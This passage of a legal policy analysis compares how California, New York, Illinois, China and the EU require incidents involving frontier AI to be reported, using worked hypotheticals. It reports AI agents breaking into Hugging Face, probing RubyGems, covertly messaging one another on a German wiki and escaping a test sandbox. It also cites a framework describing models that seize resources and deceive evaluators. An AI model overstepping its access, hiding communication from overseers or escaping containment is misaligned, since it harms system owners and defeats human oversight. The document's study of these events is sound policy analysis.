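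Catastrophic harm is the hardest to rule out, because the weights may have cost more than $1 billion to produce and property can be intangible. However, the definition of catastrophic risk requires the model itself to act, for example by carrying out a cyberattack or evading control, and here a human copied the weights. The laboratory also still has its own copy, so it could deny losing any property. A $5 billion fall in the value of its shares on the news would not count.

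The lab therefore has no duty to report the theft to Cal OES. If the lab had signed the EU's Code of Practice and the model had been on the European market, it would have had five days to report the theft to the AI Office.

Now suppose that in June the thieves use the model to disable a hospital's computers, and a patient is injured as a result. The laboratory learns of this on 20 June. Because the theft has now resulted in bodily injury, the laboratory must report it by 5 July, almost four months after discovering the theft. If nobody connects the attack to the stolen model, the duty may never arise in practice. Gomez and colleagues identified this problem with triggers that depend on confirmed harm.

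The laboratory could voluntarily tell Cal OES in March about the theft, but the details might not stay private. The Act exempts reports of *critical safety incidents* from public records law, and that exemption might not cover a report of an event that does not meet the definition. The laboratory would then have to rely on another exemption.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. These summaries are not incident reports. They could, for example, describe the risk that a model helping with a developer's own research would evade its oversight. They are due every three months unless the developer sets another "reasonable schedule" by notifying Cal OES in writing.

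The company must summarise assessments that it has made. A separate provision helps ensure that such assessments exist by requiring a large developer to describe in its published framework how it assesses and manages risk from internal use, and to follow that framework.

Snow told the August hearing that the summaries will help the state spot patterns of risk that attackers might exploit. Only Cal OES staff with a specific need to know may see them. The Legislature also left the summaries out of the annual report and out of the provision that lets officials pass incident reports to other parts of government. The summaries may be the earliest warning the state gets about an unreleased model, but the Act does not provide a way to share them outside Cal OES.

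### What happens at Cal OES

A secure online portal takes both incident reports and internal-use summaries, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The center of that name is the part of Cal OES that coordinates the state's response to cyber threats.

Cal OES must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public. The Act does not set a deadline for the review or specify what the agency should do afterwards. It also does not authorize Cal OES to order a fix, inspect a laboratory or demand more information.

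Incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and rival companies cannot obtain them by request. The California Legislature justified the exemption by saying that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but the law does not list foreign governments or other developers as recipients. Before sharing a report, they must strongly consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

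From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also produce an annual report for the Legislature and the Governor, with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Few companies train models of this size, and if only one or two report an incident in a year, the agency will struggle to write anything useful without identifying them.

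The first report may contain little. Bauer-Kahan asked Snow in August whether the portal had received any reports, and Snow did not give a number. He said the state knew about that summer's intrusions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta systems because the companies had disclosed them voluntarily. Cal OES had since briefed developers on their obligations under SB 53.

### Federal standards and federal contracts

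Cal OES may let developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of California's rules on reporting critical safety incidents. The federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent to California's rules and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

A developer that chooses this option must declare it to Cal OES. Meeting the federal standard then counts as complying with California's reporting rules, and failing to meet it violates California law. Even voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on a company that opted in. The federal standard need not require reports to California, so the state could be enforcing a reporting duty without receiving the reports.

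SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a defence contract prohibited a developer from disclosing incidents on a project, the developer would have a strong argument for not reporting them to Cal OES.

### Penalties and changes to the law

A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own safety framework. Even for the smallest company in this category, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue, far below the EU's cap.

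Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents as large ones, but SB 53's penalty provision does not mention them, so the law sets no fine if they fail to report.

Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. Rob Bonta, the current Attorney General, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face intrusion, as Huo reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The Act does not prevent the Attorney General from using a company's incident report as evidence that the company broke its own framework. A company worried about this has a reason to read the definition of a critical safety incident narrowly.

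The penalty for breaking a framework could also extend reporting to more kinds of incidents. If a large developer promised in its framework to tell the state about every theft of model weights, the Attorney General could enforce that promise even if nobody was hurt. But companies write their own frameworks, and SB 53 does not require them to include this promise.

Cal OES cannot add new kinds of incident to the list. The California working group had recommended giving the responsible agency enough authority to do that. SB 53 instead requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to recommend changes to the Legislature. The required review does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident".

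Others are pressing to change that definition. OpenAI asked for a stronger law in August 2026 (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend by 16 November ways to expand incident reporting (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

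## New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires frontier developers to report the same events that California's SB 53 covers, but within 72 hours instead of 15 days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 no company has had to file a report under it.

### How the text changed

The legislature passed a much stronger bill in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Developers would also have had to report incidents to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the original text. Cozen O'Connor's *New York's RAISE Act* describes that bill's broader definition of "safety incident", which included a model acting other than at a user's request. The agent that rented forty servers might have met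 that definition, since nobody had asked it to rent them.

Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless California's law replaced its entire text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsors settled on a chapter amendment, a New York procedure in which the governor signs a bill and the legislature then passes a second one with the agreed changes. Hochul signed the original on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026.

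The amendment, which the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) sets out in full, repealed and replaced the original text. It removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and the broader definition of an incident. Legislators saved the short deadline. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline, with a report due only once an incident had definitely occurred.

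### What starts the 72-hour clock

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the reporting provision as it now stands in the state's General Business Law, gives a developer 72 hours from either of two moments:

- the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred;
- the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred.

The reasonable-belief test matters more because a company can delay a formal determination by continuing to investigate, but has less control over when the facts reach it. The section joins the two triggers with "or" and does not specify which one prevails. A company could argue that it may wait for the later one, although this would leave the reasonable-belief test with almost no purpose.

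California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. SB 53 does not define discovery, so a company can argue that it has not discovered an incident until it confirms what happened.

Both laws can be applied to the stolen-weights example if the events take place in 2027. Suppose that on 12 June the hospital sends computer logs to the laboratory which suggest that the stolen model carried out the attack that injured a patient. The laboratory's engineers confirm this on 20 June.

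| Date in 2027 | What happens | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | The laboratory discovers the theft; nobody is hurt | No duty to report | No duty to report |
| 12 June | The hospital's logs arrive | The 72 hours start | The 15 days start only if this counts as discovery |
| 15 June | | Report due | |
| 20 June | Engineers confirm the link | | The 15 days start now at the latest |
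| 27 June | | | Report due if discovery was on 12 June |
| 5 July | | | Report due if discovery was on 20 June |

New York would receive its report 12 to 20 days before California, perhaps while the thieves were still attacking other hospitals. But its shorter deadline would not help during the three months between the discovery of the theft and the arrival of the logs, because neither state's law would require a report in that period.

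New York also copied California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger. If the logs showed that the thieves still controlled the hospital's equipment, the laboratory would have until 13 June to tell the police or another suitable authority. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), reads this as an extra duty, so a company that has called the police would still have to report to the state within 72 hours. The Act's wording is as unclear on this point as California's.

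The Act does not address incidents that happen before it takes effect but are discovered afterwards. If a company learns in January 2027 that its model injured someone in December 2026, the wording seems to favour requiring a report, because the deadline runs from when the company learns of the injury rather than when it happened.

### What a report contains

The official form must include the same four items as California's. One is a "short and plain statement" of what happened, which a company can write in three days. As in California, companies may amend their reports but don't have to, so the statute guarantees the early notice that Wei and Heim recommend but not the later findings.

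The Act has no provision on models that an outsider has modified. The closest provision is section 1427(3), which preserves a large frontier developer's right to assert that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, interpret the governor's changes as allowing a reporting company to distinguish what it controlled from what third parties did.

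Suppose someone downloads a frontier model, removes its safeguards and loses control of the altered copy, which then injures a bystander. The original developer could use its report to blame the person who removed the safeguards, but section 1427(3) concerns responsibility for harm and does not excuse anyone from reporting. The developer must report the injury only if the altered copy is still one of "its frontier models", and the Act leaves that open. The person who altered the copy would rarely have to report, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. If the copy no longer counts as the original developer's model, probably nobody has to report the injury.

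### What New York took from California

New York copied the definition of a critical safety incident from California's SB 53, along with the computing threshold for a frontier model and the $500 million revenue threshold for a large frontier developer. California officials concluded that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet SB 53's definition. Any event that does not meet that definition should not meet New York's either.

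Section 1422 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, although some accounts, including Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* (2026), describe this as a duty of large developers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but only from large developers. The bill that passed in June 2025 would have allowed fines of $10 million and $30 million.

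The Center for Data Innovation's *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) argues that the remaining differences between New York and California create friction for companies that face the same risks. The argument is somewhat convincing for paperwork and fees but less so for incident reports, because both states define an incident the same way and a company that meets New York's deadline can send much the same report to California.

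The RAISE Act leaves out California's whistleblower protections. MultiState reports that the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, believed state labour law already covered most of the same conduct. The attorney general's office has since publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous AI development.

### A new office with power to make rules

Reports go to the Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) office, a new part of the New York Department of Financial Services (DFS), which otherwise regulates banks and insurers. The office's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, came from an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Governor Hochul announced his appointment on 21 September 2026, little more than three months before the first reports could arrive.

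DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the unit was still hiring.

To register, a large frontier developer files a disclosure statement, which California does not require. Without a current one, it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement must give:

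- every name under which the company does business;
- its main address and the address of each New York office;
- its major owners, meaning anyone with 5 percent or more of a private company or 50 percent or more of a listed one;
- three people whom the state can contact.

The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially. DIGIT can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day a statement is missing or false, and it publishes a list of the companies that have filed. Large developers also share the cost of running the office. The state does not learn of incidents through these filings, but they give officials someone to call when they hear of one from another source.

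DIGIT's rulemaking power could matter more for incident reporting than any of the other additions. Section 1429 lets the office consider further reporting requirements that would serve safety and transparency, such as requiring information after a critical safety incident. DIGIT could use this power to require the follow-up report that the statute leaves optional.

The office might go further and require reports of events outside the statutory definition, such as a theft of weights that has hurt nobody. Cal OES has no comparable power. A company could object that the legislature defined a critical safety incident deliberately and that an agency cannot widen the definition by relabeling an event. The office could reasonably answer that section 1429 refers to "additional" requirements and does not confine them to critical safety incidents. Any rule would first have to go through a public comment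 period, as Davis Polk notes.

New York also closed a gap that California left in its rules on federal standards. A developer that follows a federal reporting standard instead of New York's must send the state a copy of each report when it files the report federally. No suitable federal standard existed when the governor signed the amendment.

### Models with a link to New York

The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". SB 53 has no such limit. MultiState suggests that New York's limit could help the Act survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine courts use to strike down state laws that interfere too much with interstate trade. A lawsuit is a real risk because President Trump's executive order of December 2025 announced a task force to challenge state AI laws.

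The limit changes little for a model already on the market. The test depends on where the model is, regardless of where the incident happens. If people in Brooklyn can use a chatbot, its developer has deployed it in New York and must report a qualifying injury it causes in Warsaw.

It is harder to tell whether the Act covers unreleased models. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points out that most of the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion were instances of a research model that OpenAI had not released. A model trained in Texas and used only by company staff in San Francisco has no obvious link to New York. If an engineer in Manhattan also works with it, or if it breaks into a server in Buffalo, the state could argue that the model is operating partly in New York, but the Act does not define "operating". A company could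 try to keep an internal model outside the law by not letting its New York staff work with it.

The Act also exempts accredited New York colleges and universities when they do academic research, along with Empire AI, a research computing consortium. It doesn't cover government bodies, because its definition of a "person" who can be a frontier developer includes only nongovernmental organisations.

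### Confidentiality and sharing

Incident reports are exempt from New York's public records law. As in California, that exemption might not protect a company that voluntarily reports an event below the threshold.

DIGIT has more freedom than Cal OES to share incident reports within government. It may send them to "other governmental entities" and must consider sending them to the attorney general. It can weigh factors such as the severity of the incident, any continuing risk and the need to coordinate with others. It may also consider trade secrets and security, whereas California's officials must strongly consider them. New York also allows DIGIT to share large developers' summaries of risk from internal use, which California's law does not provide for.

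The Act does not restrict "governmental entities" to American ones, so DIGIT could arguably send a report to the EU's AI Office or a Canadian regulator, although no provision requires it to. A shared report stays exempt from New York's records law, but that exemption cannot bind another state or a foreign government, so DIGIT would need some assurance of secrecy before sending anything sensitive. Narayan proposes that New York share reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use, which would not require a new law.

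Rival laboratories, cloud companies and banks are not governmental entities, and the Act gives them no right to see an incident report. DIGIT's annual reports will start in January 2028, a year after California's, and will contain only anonymised and aggregated information about incidents.

### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a 72-hour deadline that starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, and a 24-hour deadline when danger is imminent. From 1 January 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New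 York requires. Law firms disagree about who will see the results. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the developer must send a redacted audit report to both state offices within 30 days, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says it must supply a copy on request. Once both new laws are in force, a company whose model injures someone may have to report the same incident to Cal OES, DIGIT and the two Illinois offices, but none of the three laws requires a report to a federal agency.

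## China's cybersecurity and AI rules

As of early December 2026, China has no incident reporting duty written for frontier AI models. Chinese AI companies follow general rules, chiefly a set of cybersecurity measures with reporting deadlines of one to four hours. These measures cover some events that California's and New York's laws do not, such as a costly failure that injures nobody, but they probably do not cover a Chinese AI agent that breaks into servers abroad.

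### No duty for frontier models

China has no general AI law. Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In mid-October, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, still described the proposed AI laws as expert drafts.

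China's rules for particular kinds of AI do not fill the gap. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, issued joint guidelines on AI agents. They require developers to improve at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour, and they name "operational loss of control" as a risk. The Straits Times describes the guidelines as concerning a company's own controls and mentions no duty to notify the state. A coding agent would fall outside the rules on AI companions that took effect on 15 July 2026. These rules exclude work assistants and scientific research services, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

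The CAC's planned rewrite of its rules on internet information services could add a new reporting duty. The July 2026 draft has a section on AI that would strengthen the response to larger AI safety risks, according to a summary in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026). A longer account from state television, CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), describes that section mainly as rules on labelling AI-generated content and on recommendation algorithms. The only reporting duty it mentions anywhere in the draft is for platforms that see online abuse spreading quickly.

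Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, said in an interview that Chinese frontier AI regulation does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. According to the summary of the interview in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the regulation relies mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government". Any legal duty to make such reports has to come from the general rules.

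### Who must report a cybersecurity incident

The most important of these are the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, which the CAC issued on 11 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 November. They apply to network operators, meaning the owners and managers of networks and the companies that provide services over them. Chinese law defines a network as almost any system of computers that handles information, so the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, in its guide *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, expects the Measures to cover companies in every industry. An AI laboratory that runs servers in China is a network operator, and so is a foreign company that offers a chatbot over Chinese networks.

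A cybersecurity incident is an event that harms networks, information systems or the data and applications in them, and that adversely affects the country, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, a human error, a software defect or a natural disaster, so a malfunctioning AI agent could cause a reportable incident without a hacker. As in the EU's definition, some harm must already have happened, so a near miss does not count.

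Unlike the American laws, the Measures also account for outside contractors, who may see the signs of an incident first. Network operators must use contracts or similar means to require their security and maintenance contractors to tell them promptly about any incident. The contractor does not report to the state, but it breaks its contract if it withholds an incident from the operator.

### The four severity levels

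The Measures sort incidents into four levels: general, relatively large, major and particularly major. A company must report any incident above "general". An incident normally reaches a level if it meets any one of that level's criteria. The table gives the minimum figures for the main numerical criteria, as translated in Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025).

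| Effect | Relatively large | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete interruption of critical information infrastructure | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Interruption of that infrastructure's main functions | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 24 hours |
| Important government or news websites unavailable | 2 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| Share of people whose work or daily life suffers | 30% of a city-level region | 50% of a city-level region | 50% of a province |
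| Citizens whose personal information leaks | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Direct economic loss | RMB 5 million | RMB 20 million | RMB 100 million |

Critical information infrastructure means systems such as power grids and telecoms networks whose failure would seriously harm the country. An incident is also relatively large if it disrupts essential services such as water, transport or medical care for 100,000 people. The threshold for particularly major incidents is 10 million people. Morgan Lewis also gives 10 million for major incidents, but this appears to be an error because the two levels would then share a threshold.

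Other criteria have no numerical thresholds. The theft of "important data", a legal category for data that could endanger national security if leaked, must be reported if it seriously threatens national security and social stability. A final clause covers any other incident that poses a relatively serious threat to national security, social order, the economy or the public interest. This clause lets officials decide afterwards that a company should have reported an incident.

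China's threshold for economic loss is RMB 5 million, or about $700,000, while California's law covers a purely financial loss only above $1 billion. If an AI agent deleted a Chinese company's order records and cost it $2 million, the incident would be reportable in China but would fall far below California's threshold.

In the stolen-weights example, the laboratory has no duty in California and New York to report the theft until somebody is hurt. If the theft happened in Hangzhou, the laboratory might have to report it within hours, because the weights might count as important data or the theft might cause a direct loss of RMB 5 million. But the authorities may not have designated the weights as important data, and the laboratory could again deny losing any property.

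### One hour, two hours or four

The Measures set several deadlines, some for the company and others for the officials who receive its report, which is why accounts of them differ on the deadline.

| Incident | Company's deadline | First recipient | Officials' deadline for passing on major and particularly major incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involves critical information infrastructure | 1 hour | The authority that protects that infrastructure, and the police | 30 minutes, to the national CAC and the Ministry of Public Security |
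| At a central government body or its affiliate | 2 hours | The body's own cyberspace office | 1 hour, to the national CAC |
| At any other network operator | 4 hours | The provincial cyberspace administration | 1 hour, to the national CAC |

The four-hour deadline normally applies to an AI company. In China Law Library's translation of the *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, the one-hour deadline depends on which system the incident involves, but Morgan Lewis describes it as a deadline for operators of critical infrastructure. The 30-minute limit never applies to a company. China Law Library's translation also requires provincial officials to pass on every report within an hour, while Morgan Lewis limits this requirement to incidents at the two highest levels.

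The deadline runs from when the operator becomes aware of the incident. If a laboratory in Hangzhou discovers at 9 a.m. that its agent has wiped a customer's database, it must assess the severity and, if the incident is at least "relatively large," notify the Zhejiang provincial office by 1 p.m. It must also tell the police if it suspects a crime. Under New York's law, the laboratory would have 72 hours to report the incident, if it qualified.

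In China, a major incident at an ordinary company should reach the national regulator within five hours of its discovery. Agencies and officials who fail to pass on a report face sanctions themselves. The EU, California and New York do not give officials a deadline in hours.

### What the report contains and what silence costs

China requires much more detail in an incident report than California, which requires only a "short and plain statement". The report must describe the affected system, the damage, the response so far, the probable cause and how the incident might develop. It must also include leads for investigators, such as possible attackers, the route they took and the weaknesses they exploited. These details would help another company facing the same attack.

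If the company cannot establish the cause or likely course in time, it may first report only the basic facts and what it has done. Sources disagree about when the rest is due. China Law Library gives 24 hours, and Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, gives 72. Zhong Lun says only that the company must supplement the report promptly, so planning for 24 hours is safer. Within 30 days of resolving the incident, the company must also submit a full analysis, including who was responsible and what it has fixed.

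The Measures leave penalties to other laws. Under the amended Cybersecurity Law, fines for the most serious violations can reach RMB 10 million for a company and RMB 1 million for an individual, according to Inside Privacy. Zhong Lun notes that if the failure also breaks the law on personal information, the maximum rises to RMB 50 million or 5 percent of annual turnover.

Officials may reduce or waive a company's penalty if it had reasonable protections, followed its emergency plan, limited the damage and reported on time. This partly addresses Wei and Heim's concern that fear of punishment discourages reporting. But leniency is discretionary, and a company with poor security will not qualify even if it reports honestly.

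The police also check compliance. In Yicai's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全 需要我们共同维护* (2026), published on 6 December, the Ministry of Public Security's cyber bureau describes inspecting network operators on their general security duties. In advice to AI providers, it warns that filing a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which the state requires before many public launches, does not prove the model is safe. Companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services by 31 October, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The state therefore knows who runs most public AI services before an incident occurs.

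### Illegal content and misuse

China's Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, contain a separate reporting duty in Article 14. It has two triggers:

- The provider discovers illegal content. It must promptly stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities.
- The provider discovers that a user is using the service for illegal activity. It must warn, restrict or cut off the user, keep records and report to the authorities.

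Rules on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and similar material, require providers to remove illegal or harmful content and report it to the CAC and other departments. Neither set of rules gives a reporting deadline in hours. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) counts both among several mandatory reporting requirements for Chinese AI companies. Both are mandatory, but they concern what a model produces or what people do with it. Article 14 clearly applies if a user tells an agent to break into a bank. But if the agent breaks in on its own initiative while doing an innocent task, the user has done nothing illegal, and the company would have to decide whether a string of commands is "illegal content".

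The generative AI measures also exclude technology that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory testing an unreleased model therefore has no duty under Article 14. The EU similarly exempts research before release.

### The amended Cybersecurity Law

The first major revision of China's 2017 Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 and added the law's first mention of AI. The new article supports AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and calls for stronger ethical norms and safety oversight. AI Safety in China concludes that the article creates no new binding obligations for AI developers and serves mainly as a policy signal.

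The change on conduct abroad is stronger. The old law let China act against foreign activity that harmed its critical information infrastructure. The new one covers any foreign conduct that endangers China's network security, and in serious cases the authorities can freeze assets. If an American company's agent broke into servers in Shanghai, China could use this power against the company.

The provision does not apply when a Chinese company's agent breaks into servers in America, because it protects only China's networks. China's regulations on network data, the *网络数据安全管理条例*, similarly impose liability for data processing abroad that harms China's national security, its public interest or the rights of its citizens and organisations.

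Article 10 of those regulations also requires a company that handles network data to fix any security defect it finds in its own product or service, tell users and report it to the authorities, even if the defect has caused no harm. The company must report within 24 hours if the defect endangers national security or the public interest. A released AI agent that repeatedly bypassed its own safeguards might have a security defect in this sense, though the drafters were probably thinking of ordinary software bugs.

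### Software vulnerabilities

Since 1 September 2021, China has had separate rules for vulnerabilities, meaning flaws in software or hardware that an attacker could exploit. A company that learns of one in its own product must report it within two days to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. This duty is hazard-based because it applies even if no attack has taken place. The platform must immediately pass the details to the national computer emergency team and a police-run information centre. Few reporting laws require onward sharing so clearly, although this requirement applies only within the Chinese state.

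People who find flaws in someone else's product generally may not publish details before the maker has a fix. They also may not give unpublished details to any organisation or person abroad, except the maker.

In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used free logging tool, and told the Apache Software Foundation, the American body that maintains it. The rules allowed this because Apache was the maker. But Chinese media reported that the ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform, because the company had not told the ministry promptly. Other Chinese companies could reasonably conclude that they should tell the government no later than they tell a foreign maker.

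These rules can stop a warning from reaching the people at risk. Suppose a Chinese laboratory's agent finds an unknown flaw in a database program and uses it to enter a hospital's network in Canada. The laboratory can describe the flaw to the program's maker. Until the details are public, it cannot describe the flaw to the hospital, to other foreign hospitals that use the program, or to a rival laboratory in California whose agent might find the same flaw. It could still tell the hospital about the intrusion, as long as it didn't explain how it happened.

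### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) comes closest among Chinese documents to describing such incidents, but it is not a law. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote it under the CAC's guidance and released it on 14 September 2026. Wen Yuheng, a law professor, said on state television that the framework is not compulsory but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies (interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly thought the previous version might preview technical standards and possibly regulation.

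The framework warns that a model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation to finish a task. It may also bypass security controls, deceive its evaluators or refuse instructions. TC260 cites industry reports of a model that escaped its test environment and broke into real external systems to improve its score. It adds that an agent pursuing a legitimate goal could launch an attack on its own and, in severe cases, cause widespread security incidents without warning.

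For incidents, the framework calls for a system that combines laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. This is a goal for the government and sets no deadline for companies. In September 2025, the same committee published a more practical practice guide, which explains how to classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents, according to AI Safety in China. Like the framework, it is voluntary. China therefore has a detailed official account of agents that seize resources and a scale for grading AI incidents, but no rule linking them to a duty to report.

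### A Chinese agent on foreign servers

The forty-server example can test all of these rules together. Suppose the laboratory is in Hangzhou, the cloud company is in Singapore and the agent is unreleased. No system inside China stops working.

The 2025 Measures bind the laboratory because it operates a network in China, but they may not cover this incident. Inside Privacy says they appear to apply only to incidents within China's borders, so even a foreign breach affecting Chinese people's data may fall outside them. The wording is less clear, because the limit to China describes the operator's networks and services and does not expressly say where the incident must happen. But the incident must also harm "the country, society, and economy", which most naturally means China's. A few thousand dollars of server rental is also far below the RMB 5 million threshold.

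The remaining rules add little. Article 14 does not apply because the model is unreleased and no user asked for anything illegal. The amended Cybersecurity Law deals with threats to China from abroad. The vulnerability rules impose no duty because a password left in a public file is not a flaw in a product. For the same reason, they do not stop the laboratory from warning the cloud company. Article 10 of the data regulations covers defects in products and services a company provides, but the laboratory has not yet provided this agent to anyone.

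The laboratory therefore probably has no duty to tell any Chinese authority, and none of these rules would require it to tell the cloud company, the bank or the Singaporean government. The main doubt comes from the final clause of the severity criteria. If the intrusion caused a diplomatic dispute, the CAC could decide under that clause that it had seriously threatened the public interest, and a cautious company might report early to avoid arguing the point with the CAC.

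Small changes to the facts would have created a duty to report. If the agent had also passed through a server in Shanghai and caused RMB 5 million in damage there, the laboratory would have had four hours to report. If the agent had been on sale to the Chinese public and a customer had told it to steal the password, Article 14 would have required a report about the customer.

In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reports. A sandbox is a sealed test environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. The Measures would not have required Moonshot to report the escape unless it also harmed networks or data and had a serious enough effect on China.

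## OpenAI's 2026 intrusions and the EU reporting duty

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents used or broke into other people's computer systems in three episodes, which were the first serious test of the EU's reporting duty. OpenAI reported the break-in at Hugging Face to the AI Office but apparently did not report the other two episodes. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act required OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face break-in.

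| Episode | Who found it | When OpenAI knew | When the public knew | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems software registry, May | Independent security researchers | Unclear | 11 September | None by 18 September |
| German wiki, May to July | Outside researchers | Weeks before the public, according to Reuters | 4 September | Apparently none |
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July (the intrusion), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Yes, on an undisclosed date |

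All three began before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models, but the duty to report had already applied for almost a year.

### The RubyGems registry

RubyGems is a public registry of software for the Ruby programming language. On 11 September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May, including by trying to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about security flaws.

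A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the episode and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report. Even if the researchers are right, OpenAI may not have had to file one. If an attempt to exploit a flaw causes no serious harm, it is at most a near miss, and neither the Act nor the Code of Practice requires separate reports of near misses.

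### The German wiki

In May, OpenAI's agents began passing messages to one another on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They wrote 17,000 or 18,000 posts (sources differ) over about two months. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found the posts, rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published a report on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

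The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports, citing Reuters, that OpenAI's leadership had learned about the wiki weeks earlier and kept it hidden while dealing with the fallout from Hugging Face. A spokesperson said OpenAI's legal team had not discouraged an investigation.

The agents do not seem to have stolen anything, and nobody has shown measurable harm. But they gained a communication channel on someone else's website that OpenAI had not given them, which is resource acquisition.

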